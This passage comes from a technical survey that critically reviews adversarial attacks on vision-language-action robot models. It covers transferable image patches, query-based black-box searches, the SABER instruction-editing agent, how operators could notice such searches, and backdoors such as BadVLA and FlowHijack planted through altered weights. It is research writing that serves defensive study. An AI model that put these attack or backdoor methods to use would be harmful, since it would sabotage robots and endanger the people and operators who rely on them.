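Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether attacks transfer to VLAs in *Manipulation Facing Threats*. To separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of its data, they gave the attacker four levels of access. They attacked OpenVLA and LLaRA, a VLA derived from the public vision-language model LLaVA.

| Level | Model used to make the patch | Images and prompts used | LLaRA failures | OpenVLA failures |
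|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | None | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| Black box | The victim's public base model | General photographs and questions | 17.4% | 40.8% |
| Robotic black box | The victim's public base model | The same, plus robot images and instructions | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| Grey box | The victim itself | General photographs and questions | 20.5% | Not tested |
| White box | The victim itself | All of the above | 94.5% | 100% |

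The "grey box" attacker here can read the whole victim model and lacks only the robot data, whereas the ADVLA attacker could read only part of the victim model.

On LLaRA, an attacker needed both robot images and the victim's weights to gain much. Robot images added 74 percentage points for an attacker who had the weights, but 1.9 points for one who had only the base model.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can significantly compromise a victim with its base model alone, but their results don't support this. The transferred patch raised LLaRA's failure rate by only 3.4 points and did not raise OpenVLA's, and the study had no random patch for comparison. Blurring the image raised the failure rate to 60.8% on LLaRA and 87.5% on OpenVLA. The OpenVLA results are also noisy. Failure rates on individual tasks move in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 trials per task, and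 on one task the transferred patch apparently reduced failures from 55% to 5%.

### Disturbing shared image features

Later attacks targeted the model's internal representation of the image instead of its final output. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced EDPA, a grey-box attack that needs the parameters of the victim's encoders. It is "model-agnostic" in the sense that it doesn't need the language model, the action format or the type of robot. EDPA becomes a transfer attack only if the attacker substitutes a public encoder for the victim's.

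EDPA has two objectives. Let $p_i$ be the encoder's vector for position $i$ in the clean image and $p'_i$ the vector for the same position with the patch in view. The attacker maximises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau\right)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the comparison separates similar vectors. The value is high when the clean vector at a position resembles its own patched counterpart less than it resembles vectors from elsewhere in the image. The second objective changes how closely the image vectors match the words of the instruction.

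UPA-RFAS, from Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, requires a complete surrogate VLA. The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect transfer. Let $\Delta z$ be the change that a patch causes in the surrogate's image features, and $\Delta g$ the change in the victim's. If a matrix $A$ converts surrogate features into victim features, with an error that the patch can change by at most $\varepsilon$, then

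$$\|\Delta g\|_2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon$$

The smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$, measures how much of a change survives in the direction that $A$ shrinks most. If it is not too small, a large enough disturbance in the surrogate must also disturb the victim. Lu and colleagues fitted such a linear map and found that it explained about 65% of the variance in the target's features. This is good evidence of a shared structure, but the figure is an average, and the bound depends on the worst direction. The unexplained 35% could also make $\varepsilon$ large enough to make the right-hand side negative. The bound does not predict which action the victim will take, so at best it supports an untargeted attack.

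UPA-RFAS enlarges the change that its patch causes in the model's features. It also draws the language model's attention to the patch and moves the patch's features towards words such as "put" and "left" and away from the user's instruction. An inner loop adds faint noise to each image to make the optimisation harder. The feature objective produces nearly all of the attack's effect. Removing it raised the victim model's success rate from 61.5% to 85.75%, close to its level under older attacks. Removing any one of the other three components raised it by only one or two points, within the sampling error of 400 trials.

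The main victim model was OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. A patch made on the LIBERO-Long version of OpenVLA cut success from 98.25% to 5.75% on an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites. On four models, each fine-tuned on one suite, average success fell from 97% to 43.5%. Success fell to 3% on the LIBERO-Long model, which shares the surrogate's suite, but four older action-based patches also left only 3% or 4% there. The new patch beat all the older ones only on LIBERO-Spatial, where it left 66% success against 79% or more, and on LIBERO-Object, where it left 43% against 86% or more. On LIBERO-Goal it left 62%, and two older patches were slightly more effective, leaving 57% and 61%.

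All these victim models derive from the same family as the surrogate. π0 has a different base model and produces its actions by flow matching. UPA-RFAS reduced its success rate from 92% to 86%, or to 83.5% with a patch made from recordings of real robots. The paper gives no random-noise result for π0, so part of this small drop may be due to occlusion.

### The robot's own arm

Patches optimised to cause large action errors often end up looking like robot joints or grippers, although the losses don't reward this. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that this resemblance shows all VLAs must locate the robot's arm in the image before they can compute a movement towards an object. If a model mistakes the patch for the arm, it plans from the wrong starting point.

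The first test of the idea used an ordinary picture of a robot arm, with no optimisation. On the LIBERO-Spatial version of OpenVLA, the picture raised the failure rate from 16% to 66.2%, while random noise raised it only to 26.8%. The effect barely carried over to the other victim models. Across four versions of UniVLA, a VLA that learns its action representation from video, the average failure rate was 10.3% with the picture and 6.85% with noise. For CronusVLA, which combines several camera frames, the figures were 10.0% and 9.55%.

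VLA-Hijack has two objectives. The first makes the features of the patched image differ from those of the clean image, with extra weight where the encoder's attention is strongest. The second makes the patch's features resemble a robot arm, by matching them alternately to words such as "robot" and "claw" and to the average features of the real arm. Without the first objective, the attack was only about as effective as older methods. This weakens the case for the arm explanation, because the first objective disturbs features in general, much as EDPA does, and Fu and colleagues note that the attention maps highlight the target object as well as the arm.

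The headline result is an average failure rate of 63.68% over 12 victims, for a patch made on the general OpenVLA model with recordings of real robots and tested in simulation. The average combines very different results:

| Victims, four LIBERO versions each | No patch | Random noise | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.55% | 31.85% | 99.75% |
| UniVLA | 5.05% | 6.85% | 73.5% |
| CronusVLA | 8.25% | 9.55% | 17.8% |

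The UniVLA result is strong evidence of transfer, because noise had almost no effect. But OpenVLA and UniVLA are both built on Prismatic-7B, a public vision-language model, and this shared base explains the result as well as the need to locate the robot's arm does. CronusVLA also has to locate its arm, so if that need were enough for transfer, CronusVLA should have failed far more often. Using several frames may protect it, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

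The claimed lead over older attacks also warrants caution. When Fu and colleagues re-ran the three-axis action-discrepancy patch of Wang, Han and colleagues on the OpenVLA models, the failure rate was about 36%, whereas the original paper reported 100% for the same kind of test.

### Patches made on the public ancestor

In many cases the attacker has no surrogate VLA either. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker only the public vision-language model that the victim descends from and a public set of robot images and instructions. The paper describes this problem as previously unaddressed, although Cheng and colleagues had used the victim's base model as a surrogate in 2024. The new study has a better attack, far more trials and a control that the earlier study lacked.

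Their first objective works on the vectors that leave the projector and enter the language model. With $v_i$ and $v'_i$ as the clean and patched vectors at position $i$, both scaled to length one, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot v'_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(v_i\cdot v'_j/\tau)}+\lambda\,v_i\cdot v'_i\right]$$

The first term scrambles which content belongs to which position, as in EDPA. It can miss a shift that affects all positions equally, so the second term, weighted by $\lambda$, reduces the resemblance directly. The patch covers 5% of the image, but the sum runs over all 256 positions, so the optimisation favours patterns whose effect spreads beyond the patch.

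The second objective works deeper in the language model. Multiplying an intermediate vector by the model's output vocabulary matrix gives a score for how strongly an image position encodes a word such as "bowl". The attacker lowers these scores for the object, its attributes and its location. Pang and colleagues call this "instruction-grounded", but the instruction only determines which words the attacker suppresses. It cannot affect the intermediate image vectors, because Prismatic processes the image before the text.

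The strongest version combines both objectives. The results, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, are success rates:

| Victim | No patch | Random noise | Optimised patch | Lost to noise | Further loss from optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.75% | 48.98% | 33.20% | 19.77 points | 15.78 points |
| UniVLA | 93.08% | 67.55% | 45.95% | 25.53 points | 21.60 points |

More than half of OpenVLA's 35.55-point loss, 19.77 points, required no optimisation. The split for UniVLA is similar. A plain grey square reduced OpenVLA's success to 48.15%, as much as noise did. The remaining 15.78 points are still a substantial effect for an attacker who has never had access to a VLA, but comparing only the first and third columns would make that effect look more than twice as large.

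Random noise patches reduced performance much less in other studies. OpenVLA lost 4.8 points in the tests of Wang, Han and colleagues, and UniVLA lost 1.8 in those of Fu and colleagues, compared with 25.53 in those of Pang and colleagues. The difference is most likely due to placement. Wang, Han and colleagues kept the patch clear of relevant objects, whereas Pang and colleagues chose a random position for each episode, so their patch sometimes covered what the robot needed to see. Pang and colleagues also used a single UniVLA model for all four suites, while Fu and colleagues used four separate ones. The effect of a random patch therefore has to be measured in the same experiment as the attack, since a figure from another paper could be off by a factor of ten.

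Pang and colleagues find the optimised patch most effective on LIBERO-Spatial, where the success rate is 39.0% with the patch and 66.2% with noise, and least effective on LIBERO-Long, where the rates are 13.2% and 21.5%. They attribute the difference to the precise localisation that spatial tasks demand. Relative to noise, however, the patch reduces success by similar proportions, 41% on LIBERO-Spatial and 39% on LIBERO-Long. The absolute drop is smaller on LIBERO-Long because the success rate with noise is already lower there.

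On LIBERO-Spatial, the average distance between the actions with and without the patch was only about 12% greater for the optimised patch than for noise (calculated from the published similarity scores of 0.48 and 0.52), but success was 27 points lower. Small errors may accumulate over an episode, or the patch may cause failures by disrupting a few critical moments, such as the grasp.

The attacker didn't need images of the victim's tasks. Patches optimised on the real-robot recordings in BridgeData V2 left OpenVLA with 32.90% success in the simulator, compared with 33.20% for patches optimised on LIBERO. Cheng and colleagues also found that using robot images made little difference when the attacker had access only to the base model, though their attack hardly worked with either robot images or other images.

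### How much the ancestor matters

To test whether ancestry was responsible, Pang and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenVLA with patches from two unrelated models:

| Source of the patch | What it shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing | 48.98% |
| PaliGemma-3B | A SigLIP-type encoder, without DINOv2 | 48.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | The Llama 2 language model, with a different encoder | 43.78% |
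| Prismatic-7B | Both encoders and the language model; the true ancestor | 33.20% |

The PaliGemma patch was no better than noise, so using the same type of encoder is not enough for an attack to transfer. The LLaVA patch lowered performance by about five points more than noise did, roughly a third of the effect of the patch made on the true ancestor. These comparisons support the ancestry explanation better than the experiments in the VLA-Hijack paper support the arm explanation, because they keep the victim fixed and change the surrogate. They can't show which shared part matters most, since the surrogates differ in several ways at once.

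The same study re-ran the two feature-based attacks on Prismatic. EDPA left OpenVLA with 46.20% success, only 2.78 points lower than under noise, and UPA-RFAS left it with 41.50%. Pang and colleagues note that EDPA's second objective has little to disrupt in the ancestor, which never learned to match robot images with robot instructions. They also had to switch off the parts of UPA-RFAS that require a VLA. These results with the ancestor alone are therefore not a fair measure of what the attacks achieve with the access their designers assumed.

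Pang and colleagues say operators would greatly reduce the risk by hiding which pretrained model a robot's model was built on, but developers often publish this information. Physical Intelligence, for example, disclosed that it built π0.7 on Gemma 3.

### Does flow matching protect a robot?

The ancestor attack almost completely failed against π0.5. The model succeeded in 96.6% of trials without a patch, 94.6% with a random-noise patch and 93.6% with the patch optimised on PaliGemma, its true ancestor. Pang and colleagues offer two explanations. Robot training may have changed PaliGemma's weights so much that the old weaknesses disappeared, or the repeated refinement in flow matching may smooth out the disturbance before it reaches the arm. They ran no experiment to distinguish between the two.

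The smoothing explanation has a theoretical weakness. A flow-matching model adds up predicted directions, and every prediction depends on the same corrupted image. Suppose the patch shifts the predicted direction by a constant $\Delta$ in each of ten steps. The shift in the final action is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}0.1\,\Delta=\Delta$$

and nothing has cancelled. Averaging removes errors that vary from step to step, but a patch error has the same source each time. The calculation is a simplification, because each step also depends on the partly refined action, so later steps could correct the error or amplify it.

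Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, provide evidence from experiments. Their surrogate is FastWAM, a "world action model", which is a type of robot policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. FastWAM itself generates actions by removing noise in steps. The attacker maximises the change in its last internal vectors before the action output, then places the patch on the table under an object that the robot has to move. In the simulator the patch is a square 25 centimetres wide. The table gives success rates for one of their two patches, with the π0.5 result for comparison:

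| Victim | Action output | Surrogate | No patch | Random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Flow matching | PaliGemma, its ancestor | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| π0 | Flow matching | FastWAM | 93.0% | 76.25% | 24.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous values | FastWAM | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% |
| LaWAM | Not stated | FastWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | Not stated | FastWAM | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.25% |

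The other patch, which uses a different distance measure, gave similar results, including 36.75% on LaWAM and 26.0% on π0.

The π0 result is evidence against the smoothing explanation. π0 produces its actions by flow matching, yet it lost 52 points beyond the effect of noise, more than OpenVLA-OFT, which has no iterative refinement. An iterative output therefore does not protect a robot in general. LaWAM also fell, from 99% to between 37% and 42%, but Liu and colleagues do not state how it produces its actions, so its result can't test a claim about flow matching.

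The two studies' results are compatible. One tested π0.5 with a patch prepared on a model that had never controlled a robot. The other tested π0 with a patch prepared on a trained robot policy, using a different objective and position and a patch sized for the table. The ancestor attack may well fail on π0.5 as reported, but for a different reason. π0.5 lost only two points to random noise, so it may tolerate obstructions better. Its second camera could help, although π0 has one too.

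Another result in the ancestor study suggests that the surrogate is the cause. A patch made on OpenVLA with the action-discrepancy objective and BridgeData V2 reduced π0.5's success to 82.9%, 11.7 points lower than with noise. No patch made on PaliGemma reduced it nearly as much, even though PaliGemma is π0.5's ancestor and OpenVLA is not. Attacks also transferred without a shared ancestor in the FastWAM experiments, since π0 descends from PaliGemma and OpenVLA-OFT from Prismatic, and FastWAM cannot descend from both.

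Robot training may give different models similar ways of using an image to choose an action. A surrogate without this training would then lack the features an attacker needs to disturb. All the models in the FastWAM experiments could also perform the same LIBERO tasks, which may have helped the attacks transfer. Testing a FastWAM patch on π0.5 and a PaliGemma patch on π0, each in the same position, would show how much of the difference comes from the surrogate.

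### Where the attacker puts the patch

The patch's position made as much difference as any choice of loss. Liu and colleagues moved one finished patch around the table. π0 succeeded in 72.75% and 77% of trials with the patch near the two lower corners of the image, 50% with it in the centre, and 24.25% with it under the target object. LaWAM succeeded in 91.25% of trials with the optimised patch in the lower right corner, about the same as with random noise under the object.

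The patch's position could also explain why UPA-RFAS seemed weak against π0. Lu and colleagues kept their patch away from objects, and π0's success rate stayed at or above 83.5%. When Liu and colleagues re-ran the method with FastWAM as the surrogate and the patch under the object, the success rate fell to 49%, compared with 76.25% for noise. The surrogate also changed, so position may account for only part of the difference.

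Moving the patch may also let the attacker choose which object the robot mishandles, though the attacker still wouldn't control what the arm does. In six tasks with two movable objects, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second one. The robots completed 10 of 300 trials, and in 87% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly. However, a patch that caused failures late in the task for any reason would give a similar result, because a robot usually handles the first object before it reaches the second. The experiment also didn't include a random patch under the second object for comparison.

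This attacker cannot inspect the victim model but needs other information and access. Preparing the patch required camera parameters, scene depth and object positions from the simulator, and a surrogate model that could already perform the tasks. The attacker must also place the patch, a conspicuous square, under a particular object before the robot starts.

There is still little physical evidence for transfer. Lu and colleagues tried their patch on a real robot in three tasks, three times each, and the robot failed all nine trials. They compared these trials with an undisturbed robot rather than one facing a sheet of printed noise, so it is unknown how many of the failures the optimised pattern caused. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but give no success rates in the main text. Fu and colleagues tested only in simulation, and Pang and colleagues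 used no physical robot.

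## Attacks that only send inputs and watch the robot

An attacker who can try inputs on the victim model can change an input, watch the result and keep the changes that do damage, so they don't need a surrogate that resembles the model. The number of attempts this takes depends on how much the attacker learns from each one and how many values they want to adjust.

### What each attempt reveals

Attackers learn the most from the model's numerical output. In the black-box version of the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the attacker submits images and instructions and receives the predicted actions. No robot has to move, so the attacker can send one scene many times with small changes. Robot services that return actions over the internet give customers this kind of access, but an attacker would need another firm's account to query that firm's private model. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026),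 in *AdvNav*, attack models that navigate through buildings. Their attacker has slightly more access, because it also sees the probability of every available move. It can therefore tell that a change has made a wrong move more likely before the model chooses that move.

An attacker who can only send inputs and watch the robot can measure how far the gripper strays from its usual path, but each measurement may take a whole episode. Whether the task succeeds or fails gives at most one bit per episode. Reliably detecting that a change to the input raises the failure rate from 50% to 51% takes tens of thousands of episodes, so this attacker can only find changes with large effects.

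### Estimating a gradient from queries

The simplest way to replace the missing gradient is to change one pixel value at a time. If $L$ is the attacker's loss, $x$ the image and $e_i$ a change to value $i$ alone, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+c\,e_i)-L(x)}{c}$$

for a small step $c$. At five control steps a second, one pass over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image takes about 8.4 hours and yields a single gradient for a single motionless scene. A hundred such steps would take 35 days.

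In practice the method would do worse than that, because a small change to one pixel value will usually leave OpenVLA's output in the same bins, making the estimate zero. π0's random starting noise can also hide a small difference in its output.

Attackers therefore change all the values at once. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, use a method called simultaneous perturbation to optimise the surface of a small ball that lies in the robot's workspace. With $P$ as the surface pattern and $\Delta$ as a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each value, the estimate is

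$$\nabla_P L\approx\frac{L(P+c\Delta)-L(P-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta^{-1}$$

It needs only two evaluations, however many values there are. But the fraction mixes the effects of all of them. Writing $g_j$ for the true gradient of value $j$, the estimate for value $i$ is approximately

$$g_i+\sum_{j\neq i}g_j\,\Delta_j\Delta_i$$

The sum averages to zero over many random draws but is large in any single draw. The ball's pattern has 49,152 values, and if all mattered equally, the error in a single estimate would typically be about 222 times the quantity the attacker wants. The attacker needs many steps, though each takes little work.

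Yang and colleagues ran 500 steps for each combination of two models and 13 tasks, or as many as 26,000 simulated episodes, not counting the undisturbed runs used for comparison. Running that many episodes on a physical robot, at half a minute each, would take nine days of continuous operation. The finished ball, with a radius of 3 centimetres, reduced average success by 31.2% to 39.9% on π0 and RDT, a diffusion-based model for two-armed robots. Yang and colleagues justify the black-box method by saying that the models' internal gradients are inaccessible, but anyone can download π0's weights, so for that model they chose the restriction.

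The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* adjusts the compressed representation inside an image generator, which has far fewer values than the pixels. At each step, the attacker tries several random variations, measures how far the resulting actions are from the target action, and moves away from the variations with a high loss. The patch also keeps the look of an ordinary picture. On OpenVLA, the failure rates were:

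| Condition | Patch made with simulated data | Patch made with real-robot data |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Harmless picture as a patch | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Queries, estimating the gradient over pixels | 42.3% | 39.3% |
| Queries, searching the image generator | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| White-box version | 100% | 100% |

On LIBERO-Long, the better query attack made 80% of tasks fail, compared with 67% for the harmless picture. Estimating the gradient over pixels caused almost no more failures than the harmless picture, so the choice of search space mattered more than having queries. As with the chosen-action patches of Wang, Han and colleagues, these percentages count failed tasks and don't measure how often the robot took the target action.

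### Searching only a few values

An attacker can avoid most of the queries by searching a few physical parameters instead of pixels. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searches the rotation of an object (three angles), the lighting (four values) or the position of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the table (two values). Its search method, CMA-ES, draws ten candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the robot under each, and shifts the distribution towards those that disrupted the robot most. Fifty rounds test 500 candidates, which takes about four hours if each needs one half-minute episode.

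The study also tested random settings to separate the effect of the search from ordinary fragility. Each pair in the table gives the failure rate under random settings, then under the worst settings the search found.

| Model | Undisturbed | Object rotation | Lighting | Picture position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0%, 83.0% | 38.0%, 63.0% | 33.0%, 71.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0%, 68.0% | 26.0%, 48.0% | 21.0%, 56.0% |
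| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5%, 88.0% | 12.5%, 34.5% | 14.3%, 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0%, 86.0% | 5.0%, 12.0% | 12.0%, 46.0% |

Placing a picture at random raised π0.5's failure rate by 8 points, and searching for the worst position added another 34. Changing the lighting hardly affected π0.5, even after a search for the worst lighting. For OpenVLA, random rotation accounted for more than half of the total rise. The rotation figures probably overstate the weakness in perception, because the search may tip an object over or turn it upside down, which can make it physically harder to grasp.

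The search by Liu, Ruan and colleagues scores each attempt by comparing each action with the one from an undisturbed run, and adds a large bonus when the task fails. An attacker without access to the action values would have to rely on the bonus alone.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches 25 values at once, including object positions, camera pose and colours, using 3,200 episodes, to find weaknesses and train them away. π0.5 succeeded in 77.4% of trials in difficult scenes found by random sampling and 55.0% in those found by CMA-ES. π0-FAST succeeded in 29.2% and 27.9%, so for that model CMA-ES was barely better than random sampling at finding hard scenes. The robot had already failed at least once in each of these test scenes, so the percentages don't estimate its success in an average scene.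 A third method, which searched for variety as well as difficulty, reduced π0.5's success to 38.0%, but a black-box attacker couldn't use it because it requires the model's internal activations. When Zhao and colleagues sampled evenly across the whole permitted range, π0-FAST failed so consistently that they found no scene with mixed results. An attacker who only wants that model to fail could therefore rearrange the scene without making any queries.

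Li, Jiang and colleagues also limit their attack to a few parameters, which control a fog-like texture added to the camera feed. They report attack success rates of 49.7% to 87.3% on three navigation systems. One of the systems runs on GPT-4V, a closed model whose gradients outsiders can't compute.

### SABER: an agent trained to edit instructions

Instructions are short, so an attacker who alters them has much less to search than one who alters images. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to edit instructions. Unlike the gradient-optimised text described earlier, this attack needs no access to the victim's weights. The editing model can introduce typing errors, replace or remove words, and add clauses, with a limit of 200 changed characters and four uses of its editing tools.

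Each training round starts with a run under the original instruction, which serves as the reference. The agent then edits the instruction, the robot tries again, and the agent receives the reward

$$R=R_O-\lambda P_{\text{stealth}}$$

When the goal is task failure, $R_O$ is 1 if the robot succeeded with the original instruction and failed with the edited one, and 0 otherwise. $P_{\text{stealth}}$ rises with the number of tool calls and changed characters, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same scenario and reinforces the best-scoring ones. Wu and colleagues trained two more agents, one rewarded for making the robot take more steps and one for causing collisions, excessive force and similar violations.

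Wu and colleagues generated the training episodes by running a frozen copy of the victim model, π0.5, in the LIBERO simulator, on seven tasks from each of the four suites. The attacker never reads the weights but needs a working copy of the victim, or unlimited use of one, and a simulator that reports the outcome. This is easy to arrange for π0.5, whose weights are public. Against a closed robot, the attacker would have to run every training episode on the robot itself or train on a different model.

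Wu and colleagues tested the trained agent against π0.5 and five other models, on three new tasks per suite with five episodes each. π0.5's success rate fell from 96.7% to 80.0%. π0.5 served as a surrogate for the other five models, whose success rates fell by 15.0 to 26.7 percentage points. The average success rate across all six fell from 93.9% to 73.3%.

Most of that drop comes from LIBERO-Goal, where success fell from 100% to 51.1%. Success fell by 8.9 points on both LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, and by 15.5 on LIBERO-Long. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the planning that goal tasks require. A simpler explanation is that in LIBERO-Goal only the instruction tells the model which task to perform. Each model ran 15 episodes per suite, so one episode shifts a model's result by 6.7 points.

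The other two agents made action sequences 55% longer and raised violations by 33%. A robot that fails usually keeps moving until time runs out, so some of the extra length may come from failed tasks.

The size of the edits is uncertain. One table lists an average of 13 changed characters for the task-failure agent, and another appears to list 76. Either figure is large for an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", which has 46 characters. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the edited instruction still describes the same task. If the agent changes the name of the object and the robot fetches the new one, the trial counts as a successful attack even though the robot followed the edited instruction.

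### How much harm ordinary rewording does

Wu and colleagues compared their trained agent with GPT-5 mini, which used the same tools without training. The trained agent reduced success by 16.7 points and GPT-5 mini reduced it by 14.5. Training mainly made the edits shorter. The study didn't test random edits of the same length.

Even a harmless rewording of an instruction can make a model fail. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 turned on a stove in LIBERO every time it was told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". They were looking for large swings in success rate, so this pair is an extreme case, but a user could cause the failure by accident, and an attacker could find it by trying a few synonyms.

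According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the language part of the model still encodes the correct task after the instruction is reworded, but the part that computes the movement mishandles it. This would explain why a model built on a capable language model can fail when the instruction uses a synonym.

Finding out whether SABER's edits do more harm than ordinary paraphrases would require testing both on the same tasks. Results from other papers can't replace that test. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that two tests of language sensitivity gave conflicting results, and that a model's robustness to visual changes didn't predict its robustness to rewording. One model ranked second on the visual test and fifth on paraphrases.

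### Gradients and fixed tricks on the same model

VLA-Fool, a test suite by Yan and colleagues, applies white-box and black-box attacks to the same fine-tuned OpenVLA. The failure rates below are averages recalculated from the results for the four LIBERO suites, because a few of the published averages don't match those results.

| Access | Change to the input | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Words chosen by gradient, without restrictions | 79.2% |
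| White-box | Vague references, such as "the object" | 74.1% |
| White-box | Altered colours, sizes or materials | 56.4% |
| White-box | Loosened spatial terms, such as "near" for "between" | 42.6% |
| White-box | Negations and comparisons | 50.9% |
| White-box | Patch among the objects | 75.8% |
| White-box | Patch on the robot's arm | 100% |
| Black-box | Added phrase that cancels the instruction | 71.4% |
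| Black-box | Added code-like nonsense | 82.3% |
| Black-box | Misleading opening phrase | 40.5% |
| Black-box | Scattered black and white pixels | 84.9% |
| Black-box | Five other kinds of image noise | 48.5% to 53.9% |

Yan and colleagues also changed the image and text together to break the match between them, which caused failure rates of 95.6% to 100%. This attack needs white-box access because it compares the model's internal vectors for the image and the text.

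A fixed string of nonsense did about as much harm as text chosen with gradients. Most of the LIBERO-Long results are multiples of 1/24, which suggests only about 24 trials, so the three-point difference is within sampling error. The image attacks are harder to compare because the noise requires access to the camera feed and a patch doesn't.

The table has no undisturbed baseline. Other studies report a 23.5% failure rate without any attack, so much of the lower figures may be ordinary failure. Under Gaussian noise, the model failed 19.1% of the time on LIBERO-Goal and 86.7% on LIBERO-Object, while the undisturbed model in other studies failed 20.8% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Because the black-box attacks use no feedback, these results are little evidence of how much queries help an attacker.

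### What an operator could notice

Wu and colleagues argue that searches with many queries are "readily detectable". This holds only if the queries reach a system that the operator or its supplier monitors. An attacker with a copy of a public model can run the queries on their own computer, so the operator sees only the finished patch or instruction. The operator also sees only the finished input when an attacker uses the fixed phrases in VLA-Fool or a transfer attack such as the one by Pang and colleagues, whose threat model excludes queries.

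A supplier may not notice an attack on its server from the number of requests alone. Query attacks on ordinary vision-language models can work within a limit of 1,000 queries per image, as in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024). The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* takes 200 steps. If each step tried ten variations on ten camera frames, the attack would need 20,000 requests. A robot that requests new actions twice a second sends that many in under three hours of normal work. The content of the attacker's requests would look unusual, because they repeat the same few scenes with one small region altered and the robot's state never advances.

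Searches on a physical robot are the easiest to notice. Trying the 500 settings in Eva-VLA would take hundreds of episodes in which someone moves a picture or a lamp and the robot fails more and more often. SABER's agent, once trained elsewhere, needs only one edited instruction per attempt, so an operator would have to read the instructions to notice the attack, because the number of queries would look normal.

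## Attacks that alter the weights or the training process

An attacker who can change the model's weights can add a weakness instead of having to find an existing one, as an attacker who can only choose the model's inputs must. The attacker can tie the new weakness to a trigger so that ordinary tests don't reveal it.

An attacker who can read the weights can't necessarily change them. Editing a downloaded copy of OpenVLA, for example, has no effect on other people's robots. The attacker also needs a way to get the altered weights onto a robot, and four kinds of people might have one:

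- A hired training service takes the customer's demonstrations and returns a finished model, or runs the model on its own servers. It controls the data, the loss and the weights.
- A publisher of checkpoints or adapters (small files of added weights, such as LoRA produces) controls the model until its release. The user may then train it further.
- An insider at the operator can replace the file that the robot loads, after all training has finished.
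- Someone who can run a program on the robot's computer may be able to corrupt the copy of the weights in its memory, even without permission to write to the file.

The survey by Li, Yin and colleagues has no heading for weights that somebody alters after training.

### BadVLA: separate the features, then repair the model

*BadVLA* assumes a dishonest training service. The attack has two stages, and the first one trains only the part of the model that processes images (in OpenVLA, the projector). The attacker keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $f_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

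$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\|f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|^2-\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{i}\|f_\theta(x'_i)-f_\theta(x_i)\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is a clean input, $x'_i$ the same input with the trigger in view, and $f_\theta$ the features that the model computes from them. The first term keeps the clean features where they were. The second carries a minus sign, so it rewards distance between clean and triggered features. Training reduced their cosine similarity from 0.98 to 0.21.

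In the second stage, the attacker freezes the image part of the model and trains the other parts on clean demonstrations, so they learn to act only on clean features. When the trigger appears, the image part produces features unlike any that the other parts were trained on, and the model's actions become erratic, although the attacker never specifies a wrong movement. The arm starts normally, then drifts off course and misses the grasp.

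The attacker needs to control the loss only in the first stage, where the loss formula contains no actions and trains the model to keep the features of two images apart. False demonstrations cannot specify this objective, because the ordinary loss compares predicted actions with recorded ones. The second stage uses clean data and the ordinary loss, but the attacker must still decide which layers to train and in what order.

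With a red mug as the trigger, OpenVLA completed 95% to 100% of the tasks in each LIBERO suite when the mug was absent and 0% to 5% when it was present. In tests with a block of pixels as the trigger, the attack needed both terms and both stages. Removing the first term lowered average clean success from 95.9% to 74.2%, and removing the second lowered attack success from 98.8% to 1.2%. A model that had gone through only the first stage completed no tasks, with or without the trigger.

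The paper also reports that ordinary data poisoning failed. The poisoned data paired the trigger with random actions, and the resulting model completed no tasks even without the trigger. This is weak evidence that more careful poisoning would also fail.

### FlowHijack: a false direction for flow matching

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a backdoor for π0, a model that turns noise into a movement in ten small steps. The attacker fine-tunes the public model and publishes the result as an improved version.

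For scenes with the trigger, the attacker chooses a false action $A^*$ and trains the network to point towards it:

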